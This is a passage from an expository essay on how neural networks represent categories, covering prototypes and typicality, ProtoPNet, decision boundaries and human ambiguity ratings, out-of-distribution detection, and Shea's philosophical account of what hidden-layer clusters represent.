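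The mean of several activation vectors also need not be the activation vector of any possible input. Suppose the sonar network's hidden layer responds only to the angle of an echo, and an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees gives the point (cos θ, sin θ). All possible points then lie on a quarter of a circle with radius 1. Two echoes at 0 and 90 degrees give (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean is (0.5, 0.5). That point is only 0.71 from the origin, so no angle can produce it. The nearest possible point is at 45 degrees, an angle the network may never have encountered. Real layers have many more dimensions, but their possible activation vectors can also form a curved set that does not contain the mean.

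Averaging pictures causes a similar problem. Rosch made average shapes from the outlines of objects, and people could identify the average car but not the average vehicle. Shea points out that Rosch did not describe how she chose or averaged the outlines, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that a mean is more informative for a narrow category than for a broad one, whose members have less in common.

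### Image networks and people's ratings

*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) tested whether image classifiers' confidence in the right category could predict people's typicality ratings for photographs of eight kinds of object. Confidence, measured by either the readout's score or the softmax probability, correlated with the ratings. This is evidence that the most typical example is at the point of highest confidence, but not direct evidence that it is at the mean. In the table above, the mine echoes at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4) are equally far from their mean, but the network's confidence is much higher for the first. Two photographs that were equally far from their mean but differed in confidence would separate the two hypotheses if people rated one as clearly more typical than the other.

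Distance from a prototype can measure typicality only if distances in the layer match the similarities that people see. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) found that object classifiers predicted people's similarity judgements for natural images surprisingly well but missed some of the structure in those judgements.

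*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports a harder test. It compares AligNet, a model trained to bring its similarities closer to people's, with a counterpart called UnaligNet. The researchers selected the image pairs on which the two models disagreed most and asked people how similar in meaning the images in each pair were. People's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.641 with AligNet's similarities and -0.122 with UnaligNet's. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The negative correlation could be due to chance, and because the pairs were extreme cases, it doesn't mean that ordinary networks are usually this far from people. The results show that an image model's distances can be badly wrong where people's judgements are consistent, and that training can correct many of these errors.

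### Language models and people's ratings

Researchers have usually tested language models through their output. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used two tests. They first checked whether a model gives a higher probability to statements of category membership about typical items ("a robin is a bird") than about atypical ones ("a penguin is a bird"). They then gave the model a new fact about an item and measured how readily it extended the fact to the whole category, which people do more readily from typical items. The models matched people only modestly on both tests. Misra and colleagues concluded that exposure to text alone is not enough to learn typicality.

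*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) gives a more favourable result. The study changed only the item in each prompt and measured the effect on the category's probability. This probability correlated with typicality in nearly all categories for every model, though much more strongly in some categories than in others. The relationship between typicality and uncertainty depended on the type of model. Masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words, became more uncertain as items became less typical. Causal models, which learn to predict the next word, became less uncertain. Anyone who explains typicality by confidence would therefore have to specify which measure of confidence they mean.

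Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared people's ratings with language models' internal vectors. They digitised the results of three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. They collected vectors for these words from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

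First, they grouped the vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors, which represent words without context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. These scores suggest that the models recovered a good part of the human categories.

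The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's ratings. With input vectors, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. Older methods such as word2vec did better than those newer models. The correlations were also generally weaker in the layers that sorted the items best. This might be because pulling a category's members together removes the differences between good and poor examples, as neural collapse does in image classifiers, but the study doesn't establish that cause.

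These correlations don't directly test whether typical items lie near the prototype point. Shani and colleagues say they are asking whether typical items lie near the centre of their category, but their correlations measure closeness to the vector for the category's name, which can be far from the centre. "Furniture", for example, is a mass noun, so it appears in different sentences from "chair" and "table", and its vector may be far from the average of the vectors for individual pieces of furniture. Comparing each item with the mean of the other items in its category would be a fairer test of Churchland's prediction.

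A model's answers can also strongly favour typical examples. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models and compared 20 categories with people's lists. For a type of tree, 95 per cent of the models answered "oak", while 31 per cent of people listed it first. For a fruit, 14 per cent of people listed "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". The comparison is rough, because people listed as many examples as they could while each model gave a single word. Still, the results suggest that models have learned people's favourite examples but choose them over the next most common ones more often than people do. A correlation with typicality ratings could miss this difference, because it depends on the whole ranking.

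### Networks that store their prototypes

Some networks are designed to classify inputs by comparing them with stored prototypes, so an analyst doesn't have to guess which points matter. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues trained to recognise 200 species of bird. Its first part converts a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors, one for each patch of the image. For each species, the network stores ten prototype vectors, which represent parts such as heads and wings.

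The network measures the distance d between each stored prototype and each patch, and converts it into the similarity score

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a very small number. It keeps the highest score for each prototype among the 49 patches, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the species. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match with a head prototype of that species scored 3.954, and the best match with a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55.

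One part of the training loss pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Training then replaces each stored vector with that of the nearest training patch from the same species, so each prototype can be illustrated by a real piece of a photograph. This solves the problem of means that match no possible input. Any loss of accuracy is small. ProtoPNets built on six standard networks classified between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent of cropped test images correctly. They scored at most 3.5 percentage points below the same networks without prototypes, and two scored higher.

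These prototypes affect the output, but Chen and colleagues' training procedure favours parts that distinguish a species from the others and does not directly favour parts that are typical in Rosch's sense. A bird's most distinctive patch could be an unusual wing stripe, while an average-looking wing might be useless for identifying it.

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" also assumes that patches with similar activation vectors look similar to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found failures in both directions. In one experiment, they took correctly classified photographs and added noise too faint for people to notice, chosen to make a prototype match a different part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head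 had received. The network still classified the species correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The other experiment was more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves slight marks, to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and trained new networks. They then tested these networks on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs. The versions looked almost the same to people, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without compression. The networks had learned to use the compression marks, which did help to identify species in that training set. An explanation that displayed two matching patches would not have shown that the networks used these marks.

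The noise experiment used deliberate interference, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary explanations are wrong. The compression experiment is more worrying because medical images, for instance, may come from different machines that leave their own marks. It also shows that a person who inspects any prototype point by its nearest examples can draw the wrong conclusion about what those examples have in common, even when they are close in activation space.

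Hoffmann and colleagues report that adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed images, and more varied training data made ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a later method for splitting prototypes that respond to more than one concept. The method links the patches that a prototype matches if their vectors are similar enough, then splits the prototype if the linked patches form separate groups. This could make a prototype's meaning clearer, but it still relies on similarity between vectors. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, describes the gap between computational and human similarity as unresolved. It cites a related network that gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to people. The basic design remains in use, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) still describes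 these networks in terms of the similarity between image patches and prototypes taken from training images.

### Typicality effects without a stored prototype

Most psychological theories explain typicality effects by supposing that people compare new items with something they have stored, such as a list of a category's usual features or a set of remembered examples. Shea argues that a network can produce some of the same effects without storing a prototype or comparing inputs with a central point. On his account, clusters are the states that carry meaning, and a network categorises an input correctly when the input's activation vector falls within the right cluster. Inputs similar to most of the training examples tend to land near the middle of the cluster, while unusual ones land near its margins or outside it, so the network makes fewer mistakes about typical inputs.

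Shea extends this explanation to speed using networks that take several steps to settle into a final state. A typical input starts closer to one of these states than an untypical one does, so it gets there faster. A network that passes activation forward only once takes the same number of steps for every input, so on his account it can explain accuracy but not speed.

The sonar network supports Shea's main point, with one complication. Its readout uses only x - y, and its weights don't include the mine mean. The echo at the mean is 0.28 from the network's boundary, while the less central echo at (0.7, 0.4) is only 0.14 away. A disturbance of 0.2 towards the boundary would change the network's answer for the second echo but not the first, which is a typicality effect without a stored prototype. However, the echo at (0.9, 0.2) is as far from the mean as the one at (0.7, 0.4), yet it is 0.42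 from the boundary, farther than either of the others. With a linear readout, accuracy therefore depends on distance from the boundary, and it falls with distance from the centre only on the side facing another category. Shea's explanation works in all directions only if a vector must fall within the cluster to count as a member of the category.

Some networks do store prototypes. ProtoPNet was designed to, and a fully collapsed classifier in effect stores them in its readout weights, which line up with the centred category means. These cases are consistent with Shea's claim, which is only that typicality effects *can* arise without a stored prototype. But they mean that we have to examine a network's weights to find out whether it stores a prototype, because its behaviour alone can't show this.

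Shea also argues that prototypes don't determine what a concept applies to. People rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 313, and they classify the better examples faster. Yet they agree that a number is either odd or not, and that this depends only on whether it is divisible by two. The typicality effects must therefore come from how people recognise odd numbers. Shea's second example is a goldfish, which seems to be a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Even prototype theorists can accept that "pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish, in which case the pet fish prototype plays no role in determining what the concept applies to.

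His argument from error is the most relevant to networks. Someone who has seen only white cats may have a prototype that includes being white. If the prototype determined which things count as cats, this person would be right to exclude black cats. But we would normally say that they were wrong about cats, and that they could correct their prototype while still thinking about the same animals. A defender could reply that the prototype does determine the category, and that people make mistakes when they judge hastily and depart from it. This reply accounts for slips under time pressure, but not for a prototype that is itself mistaken.

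Shea doesn't regard any single objection as conclusive, and he leaves open what determines the content of human concepts. Some of his objections apply only to certain theories. One is that defining a prototype by a list of features requires concepts for those features, which need definitions of their own. An activation vector avoids this regress because its coordinates are numbers, not concepts.

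The argument from error does apply here. A sonar network that sorts by nearest mean would be wrong if the echo at (0.55, 0.5), which is nearer to the mine mean, came from a rock. If "mine" just meant "nearer to the mine mean than to the rock mean", the network could never be wrong. Adding more echoes from the end of the cylinder would move the mine mean and could correct some of these errors, without changing which objects the network is supposed to detect.

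## Are points near a boundary ambiguous cases?

The echo at (0.55, 0.5) lies very close to the line where the sonar network's output changes from "rock" to "mine". If points near a boundary are ambiguous cases, people should find this echo hard to classify too. That idea combines the claim that ambiguous inputs produce activation vectors near a boundary with the claim that vectors near a boundary come from ambiguous inputs. A network could satisfy one claim without the other, for example by placing every blurred digit near a boundary along with many clear ones.

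Testing either claim requires a measure of ambiguity that doesn't come from the network. Researchers usually ask many people to classify the same picture and record how many choose each category.

### From distance to probability

The margin of an activation vector is its distance from the nearest boundary. In the two-unit sonar network the boundary is x - y = 0.1, so the point (x, y) lies |x - y - 0.1|/√2 away from it. The readout's score, 10(x - y - 0.1), is about 14.1 times this distance. If d is the distance, counted as negative on the rock side, then

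probability of "mine" = 1/(1 + e^(-14.1d)).

On the boundary, d is 0, and "mine" and "rock" each have a probability of 0.5. The echo at (0.55, 0.5) has a d of -0.035, which gives a probability of 0.38 for "mine" and 0.62 for "rock".

The factor of 14.1 comes from the size of the readout's weights. If training tripled the weights and the constant, the boundary would not move, but the probability of "rock" for this echo would rise to 0.82. Two networks can therefore have identical margins and very different confidence. With two categories, confidence and margin still rank the inputs in the same order, but with more categories the order can differ because each pair of categories has its own factor.

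Liu and colleagues use "margin" to mean the highest probability minus the second highest, which is 0.24 for this echo. Both kinds of margin describe the activation vector or the output, so neither measures how much the input would have to change to cross the boundary.

### Do ambiguous pictures land near a boundary?

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's answers for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online and showed each person 200 pictures, with ten category names to choose from. After they removed 14 people who had failed too many checks with obvious pictures, 511,400 answers remained, about 51 per picture. The pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, which is useful here because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

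Most of the pictures are still easy to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses these answers to score how uncertain each picture's label is, and more than 80 per cent score below 0.1. It finds that the more accurate a classifier is, the more uncertain people are about the pictures it still gets wrong. This fits the claim that ambiguous pictures land near a boundary, since those would be the last pictures an improving classifier gets right. But a network could also misclassify ambiguous pictures with high confidence.

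Peterson and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities directly, using the cross-entropy between people's answers and the network's output. For one picture this is -Σ p_c log q_c, where p_c is the share of people who chose category c and q_c is the network's probability for it. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer "cat" and 40 per cent "dog". A network with the same probabilities scores 0.67, while one that gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 scores 1.85, although both choose "cat". (The best possible score is above zero because people themselves disagree.)

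Networks trained in the usual way, with one label per picture, matched people poorly. The table shows VGG's results on pictures it had not trained on.

| Training of VGG | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Standard training only | 0.71 |
| Further training with single labels | 0.54 |
| Further training with each category's average answers | 0.42 |
| Further training with each picture's own answers | 0.34 |

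The third row used only ten sets of proportions, one per category, so much of the improvement came from information about which categories people tend to confuse. The rest came from information about individual pictures. Higher accuracy did not guarantee a better match to people, since the most accurate of the eight designs that Peterson and colleagues tested was not among the three closest.

These results are evidence that a network's confidence is a poor estimate of how people will divide, but they are weaker evidence about where the points lie. If a network's readout weights were too large, its probabilities would all be too extreme and its cross-entropy would be high, even if it ranked the pictures by margin exactly as people rank them by ambiguity. However, training on people's answers improved agreement with them about the second most likely category by about 5 per cent on average.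 Networks trained on single labels therefore probably place some ambiguous pictures near a different boundary from the one where people hesitate.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that were meant to be ambiguous and asked people to read them. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the network's probability or all the people's answers go to one digit, and highest when they spread evenly over all ten. The rank correlation between VGG's entropy and people's was only 0.08. It was 0.74 after further training on people's answers, so VGG could learn to rank the digits by uncertainty much as people did, but had not learned this from ordinary labels. The correlation before that training may be higher for ordinary digits, because the generated set contained few that both people and networks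 would find clear.

### How single labels move ambiguous training examples

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on whether a picture shows a cat, and the training set labels it "cat." Because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the picture's activation vector away from the boundary and further into the cat region.

The push is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the labelled category, so it is strongest for the examples that fit their labels worst. If the echo at (0.55, 0.5) had the label "mine", its push would be 0.62, about 35 times that of an echo at the mine mean. A mislabelled example would get an even larger push, towards the wrong prototype. If training continued until neural collapse was complete, ambiguous and mislabelled examples would both end up on the prototype points of their labels, and their positions would no longer show that they were unusual.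 This applies only to the training examples. A new blurred picture can still land near a boundary, so an analyst looking for ambiguous cases should examine inputs the network has not trained on.

Training on the proportion of people who chose each label removes the pressure to move examples away from the boundary. If 60% of people chose "cat" for an example, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of exactly 0.6. In the sonar network, a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a point 0.03 from the boundary, so training would not move an example with a target of 0.6 away from that point.

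Peterson and colleagues also tried drawing a new single label for each picture on every pass over the data, at random from people's answers. This picture would then be labelled a cat on about 60 per cent of passes and a dog on the others. VGG's cross-entropy was 0.35, almost the same as with the full proportions. The problem with ordinary training is therefore that it repeats the same label on every pass. A training set with many similar ambiguous pictures under different labels might have much the same effect as changing the labels, provided the network didn't memorise each picture separately.

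Networks trained on people's answers were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their accuracy rose a little, with the largest gains on pictures that differed from the training set. On a test that included zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent.

### Clear pictures on a boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output, although people still see the same thing in it. Such examples show that a point on a boundary can come from an unambiguous input. If someone gradually fades a clear picture of a dog into an altered version that the network classifies as a cat, the network's probabilities change continuously. At some stage the two most likely categories must therefore be equally likely, and the activation vector is then on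 a boundary. The picture at that stage differs from the original less than the final one does, so if people see a clear dog in the final picture, they will see one there too.

Altered pictures can lie far past the boundary. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf changed each pixel value in CIFAR-10 test pictures by at most a tenth of its range, which people may notice as faint noise. The network's average confidence was 0.949 on the original pictures and 1.000 on the altered ones. In random pairs of one original and one altered picture, the altered one had the lower confidence about 3 per cent of the time.

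A small change to a picture can have a large effect because the picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, each with a weight of 0.1 or -0.1. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 3.1 to the score. In a two-category network, a shift of 3.1 against the chosen category would lower its probability from 0.88 to 0.26. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.06. A clear picture can therefore be close to a boundary in a few particular directions and far from it in almost all others.

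The evidence on whether such changes affect people is mixed. Wei and colleagues describe one experiment in which changes that altered networks' answers also influenced people's choices. In another, changes designed for standard networks had no effect on people, but small changes designed using networks hardened against attack disrupted what people saw. Hardened networks may therefore have boundaries closer to people's.

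Wei and colleagues ran a broader test, in which they tried to generate pictures of digits near boundaries and see whether people disagreed about them. For some pictures, they aimed for equal probabilities of two digits, such as 3 and 7. For others, they aimed for one network to answer "3" confidently and another to answer "7" confidently. A picture of the second kind lies between the two networks' boundaries and need not be close to either.

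Pictures generated from boundaries alone are often too noisy for people to recognise anything in them. Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in steps, to keep theirs looking like handwriting. Their study can therefore support the claim about boundary points only for inputs that look natural.

The 246 participants gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 pictures, and they disagreed about more than half of the pictures. With about six answers per picture, even a 12 per cent chance that each answer departed from the usual one, through ambiguity or carelessness, would produce some disagreement about 54 per cent of the pictures. For almost 80 per cent of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, but this figure includes pictures for which nearly everyone chose the same digit.

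A group may also disagree about an image when each person is sure of what they see, with half clearly seeing a 3 and the other half a 5. Wei and colleagues adapted networks to individual participants, then generated images intended to make one person in a pair see one digit and the other person see another. When the two did choose different target digits, each chose the one intended for them about 12 per cent more often than with the original pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) extends the method to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 participants, and likewise proposes that people draw the boundaries between expressions in different places.

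### Unfamiliar inputs far from every boundary

Because decision regions cover the whole activation space, an input unlike anything in the training data can lie deep inside one. Hein and colleagues proved that networks of rectified linear units classify some inputs with near-certain confidence in almost every direction away from the training data.

Their proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of convex pieces. Within a piece, each unit is either on throughout or off throughout, so every category's score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Now multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a convex piece after leaving it, and there are only finitely many pieces, so it eventually stays in one piece for good. From then on, the score of category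 k is

α(v_k·x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are that piece's weights and constant for the category. The differences between the scores grow in proportion to α. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probabilities, so the probability of the leading category approaches 1. The only condition is that no two categories have the same weights within a piece, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

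The sonar network would behave the same way if its activation values had no upper limit. It classifies (0.3, 0.25) as a rock with a confidence of 0.62. Doubling both values gives (0.6, 0.5), which is exactly on the boundary. Multiplying the original values by 20 gives (6, 5), which the network classifies as a mine with a confidence of 0.9999. That point is 7.0 from the mine prototype, while all the recorded mine echoes are within 0.15 of the prototype.

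The theorem does not apply directly to real pictures, because they have a maximum brightness, but Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on unfamiliar real pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary test pictures would also have accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

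Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Far from all of these examples, every score approaches zero, so each of K categories gets a probability of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra category to the network and proves that this category dominates the original ones far from the training data.

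Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers to 0.26. Its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on pictures from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training set but show other kinds of objects.

### Measuring distance from the prototype points

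The point (6, 5) has a large margin but is obviously far from both prototypes, so distance from the prototypes could expose it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this principle. They computed each category's mean μ_c and a single estimate Σ of how activation vectors vary around their means. For a new vector h, the squared distance to category c is

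(h - μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h - μ_c),

which is the covariance-scaled distance from the first section. The detector rejects an input if even the nearest mean is too far away.

With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence alone rejected 32 per cent of the house-number pictures, and distance in the last hidden layer rejected 55 per cent. Adding distances from earlier layers raised the rejection rate to 91 per cent, and slightly adjusting each input before measuring raised it to 96. Most of the improvement over confidence alone came from these two additions. The earlier layers may help because training on categories removes details from the last layer that would mark a picture as unfamiliar.

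The detector also rejected 95.8 per cent of the pictures from one kind of adversarial attack. The attack had moved these pictures into the wrong decision region, but not into the cluster of recorded points inside it. An attacker who knew about the detector could aim for the cluster too, so this result does not guarantee protection.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet-trained networks, using five collections of unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the average percentage of unfamiliar pictures that each measure wrongly accepted, with thresholds again set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary pictures.

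| Measure | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 52.7% |
| Highest readout score, before softmax | 49.0% |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 48.9% |
| Covariance-scaled distance to nearest mean | 42.5% |
| The same, with all activation vectors rescaled to length 1 | 34.9% |

Distance from the prototypes works better than confidence for rejecting unfamiliar pictures, but even the best of these measures accepted more than a third of them on average. It accepted 17.7 per cent on the network where it worked best.

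Rescaling helped because many of the networks violated an assumption of Lee and colleagues' method, that every category's points scatter around their mean in the same way. The lengths of the activation vectors in these networks varied much more than this assumption allows, so inputs with short vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. For example, a picture of a single plain colour tends to activate a network only weakly, so it could pass as familiar. In one network, the original distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, and the rescaled version failed none. Rescaling gave no benefit in three of the 44 networks, and in two of these the vector lengths already varied about as much as the method assumes.

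### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A blurred digit that half of all readers take for a 3 and half for a 5 will remain ambiguous no matter how many digits a network trains on. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. They call uncertainty epistemic when more examples could reduce it, as when a network has never seen a house number. Four points in the sonar network show how both kinds relate to the margin, again assuming that the network's activation values have no upper limit.

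| Point | Distance from boundary | Distance from nearest prototype | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.982 |
| (0.55, 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.622 |
| (5.05, 4.95) | 0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| (6, 5) | 0.64 | 7.0 | 0.9999 |

The points (0.55, 0.5) and (5.05, 4.95) both have very small margins, but only (0.55, 0.5) is near the recorded echoes. The point (6, 5) has the largest margin of the four, although nothing in the training data resembles it. A margin can therefore indicate ambiguity only if separate evidence shows that the input is familiar, and it cannot show that the network lacks knowledge of an input.

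Distance from the prototypes has the opposite weakness. In a strongly collapsed network, each category's points are packed so tightly that any point between two prototypes is very far from both relative to that spread. By this measure, a picture halfway between a cat and a dog could look as unfamiliar as a picture of a house number.

Another option is to compare different versions of the same network. Liu and colleagues saved versions at many stages of training and measured how much each test picture's probabilities differed between them. Misclassified pictures varied more than correctly classified ones. Combining this variation with the margin found errors sooner than competing methods did, by 1.5 to 16.6 per cent on their main measure. But Liu and colleagues expect probabilities to vary for ambiguous pictures too, so high variation doesn't identify the cause. Asking several people can identify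 it, because they will disagree about an ambiguous picture but agree on a clear photograph of a house number, even if the network's probabilities for it vary.

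## What makes a region represent a category?

If a rock's echo lands in the sonar network's mine region, we say that the network has made a mistake. It is only a mistake if the region represents mines, and a region can match a category closely without representing it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on inputs of 32 numbers, each 0 or 1. One task was to output the value of a particular input unit. Before any training, a linear probe could recover this value from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The layer had one region for 0 and another for 1, although the network had not yet learned to output either value.

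Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents something, from its content, what that state represents. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, define a representation's content as the conditions under which it is correct, and its target as the thing it is about. In the sonar network, the vehicle might be an activation vector or a whole region. The target is the object that reflected the sound, and the content might be that this object is a metal cylinder.

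*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical test for whether a pattern of activity represents something. An observer must be able to read the information from the pattern reliably, and changing the pattern must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. The untrained network meets only the first condition. But even a network that meets both could be detecting metal cylinders, metal objects in general or a certain kind of echo, so we also need a theory of content.

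### Clusters as vehicles

Shea proposed such a theory in his 2003 thesis and argued again for representation in neural networks in the article *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). He was replacing the view that each hidden unit has its own content and that an activation vector combines these contents. On that view, one finds a unit's content by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

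On one view, each unit in a layer represents the inputs it responds to most, but these are often a long list of unrelated alternatives. Adding a unit to the layer also changes the content of every activation vector, and two networks that do the same task rarely have matching units. Shea's most pointed objection is that this method would also give contents to the units of an untrained network, since each of them responds to some inputs more than others. A defender could reply that a network applies its activation function to each unit separately, so units are real parts of the mechanism. Shea thinks that Fodor and Lepore's criticisms of Churchland largely assumed this unit-by-unit view.

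Shea takes clusters as the vehicles instead. To find them, an analyst records the activation vectors of the training inputs that the trained network classifies correctly, then groups those that are relatively close together. An untrained network has no vehicles on this account, because it has not yet learned to give correct answers. This is partly a matter of definition, since the vectors of an untrained network can also form clusters when the inputs of a category are already similar. Shea later used neural networks in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* to argue that a new representation can develop without an explanation in terms of content.

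The proposal has a modest and a radical version. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the centres of the clusters, and every other activation vector is a combination of them. For example, the echo at (0.55, 0.5) equals 0.57 times the mine prototype (0.8, 0.3) plus 0.47 times the rock prototype (0.2, 0.7). By this measure it is slightly more mine than rock, yet the network outputs "rock". In larger layers, such as one with 24 units, most activation vectors aren't combinations of the two centres, because two centres span only a plane.

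The radical version ignores position within a cluster, much as a digital circuit treats every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0. But position can affect what the rest of the network does. The mine echoes at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4) belong to the same cluster, but the network classifies the first with much higher confidence. Shea accepts that the comparison with voltages is inexact, and allows a finer level of description wherever differences within a cluster affect later processing.

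His main argument for giving clusters content is that it explains how a network can be right about inputs it has never seen. He requires four conditions:

- The network correctly classifies some inputs that differ from its training inputs.
- These new inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training inputs.
- They do so because they share some property with those training inputs.
- That property is relevant to the task.

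Gorman and Sejnowski's network meets the first condition, since it classified most new echoes correctly, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it meets the others. Shea illustrates failure with an unpublished experiment on detecting camouflaged tanks. The network in that experiment did well on the original photographs but failed on a new batch. It had learned the difference between morning and afternoon light, because all the original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without were taken in the afternoon.

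### What a cluster means

Under Shea's rule for content, a cluster represents the current input as having a property that the inputs in the cluster share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in the layer's other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to whatever the outputs represent.

The rock in the sonar experiment had roughly the same shape as the cylinder. The sources of the mine echoes therefore have their shape in common, but what distinguishes them from the rock is being metal. However, "metal" and "metal cylinder" fit the recorded echoes equally well. If the echo of a metal ball landed in the mine cluster, the cluster would represent it correctly if it stands for "metal" and incorrectly if it stands for "metal cylinder".

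A cluster's content can also differ from any output. If the echoes from the cylinder's side and end formed separate clusters, their contents under the rule could be "cylinder seen from the side" and "cylinder seen from the end". Shea cites a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships. Its hidden layer had become sensitive to people's age and nationality, which were not explicit in its training data.

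The rule excludes artificial properties, such as "red or blue or green or yellow" for a cluster of red samples. Shea argues that such a property plays no part in natural laws, so it can't be causally relevant to the task. He relies on a distinction between natural and artificial properties that philosophers have long found hard to define, though he points out that many other theories need it too.

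Misrepresentation is possible because the training inputs help to fix a cluster's content, and a new input can land in the cluster without having the relevant property. For example, a rock's echo could land in the mine cluster. If "mine" just meant "nearer to the mine mean", the network could never be wrong. Misrepresentation in the hidden layer usually leads to a wrong output, but the network could still give the right answer by luck.

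All of this assumes that the outputs already mean something. In a classifier, they mean what its trainer intended, so two networks with identical weights could have different contents if their trainers had labelled the outputs differently. Shea accepts that the content of hidden clusters also depends on the trainer's intentions. He suggests that in natural systems, purposes that evolved by natural selection could replace those intentions. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), he argues that what determines content may differ between kinds of system.

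It is less obvious what a language model's outputs mean. If an output represents only which word comes next, Elman's cluster for human nouns represents a class of words, not human beings. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether the internal states of models trained only on text represent anything beyond patterns in language. We can't answer this with Shea's rule alone, because under that rule what a region represents depends on what the outputs represent.

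Mamak and Miłkowski set a stricter standard, by which a mechanism represents only if it responds to whether its contents are correct, for example by checking several sources of information against one another. A typewriter fails this standard because it responds to keystrokes but not to whether the typed sentence is true. A trained sonar network that passes each echo forward once wouldn't represent mines either, since it has no way to check its answer. The training procedure compared the network's answers with the correct ones, but that comparison ended with training. Under Shea's theory, the trained network still represents mines, because the content of its clusters helps to explain its success.

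### Does closeness mean similar treatment?

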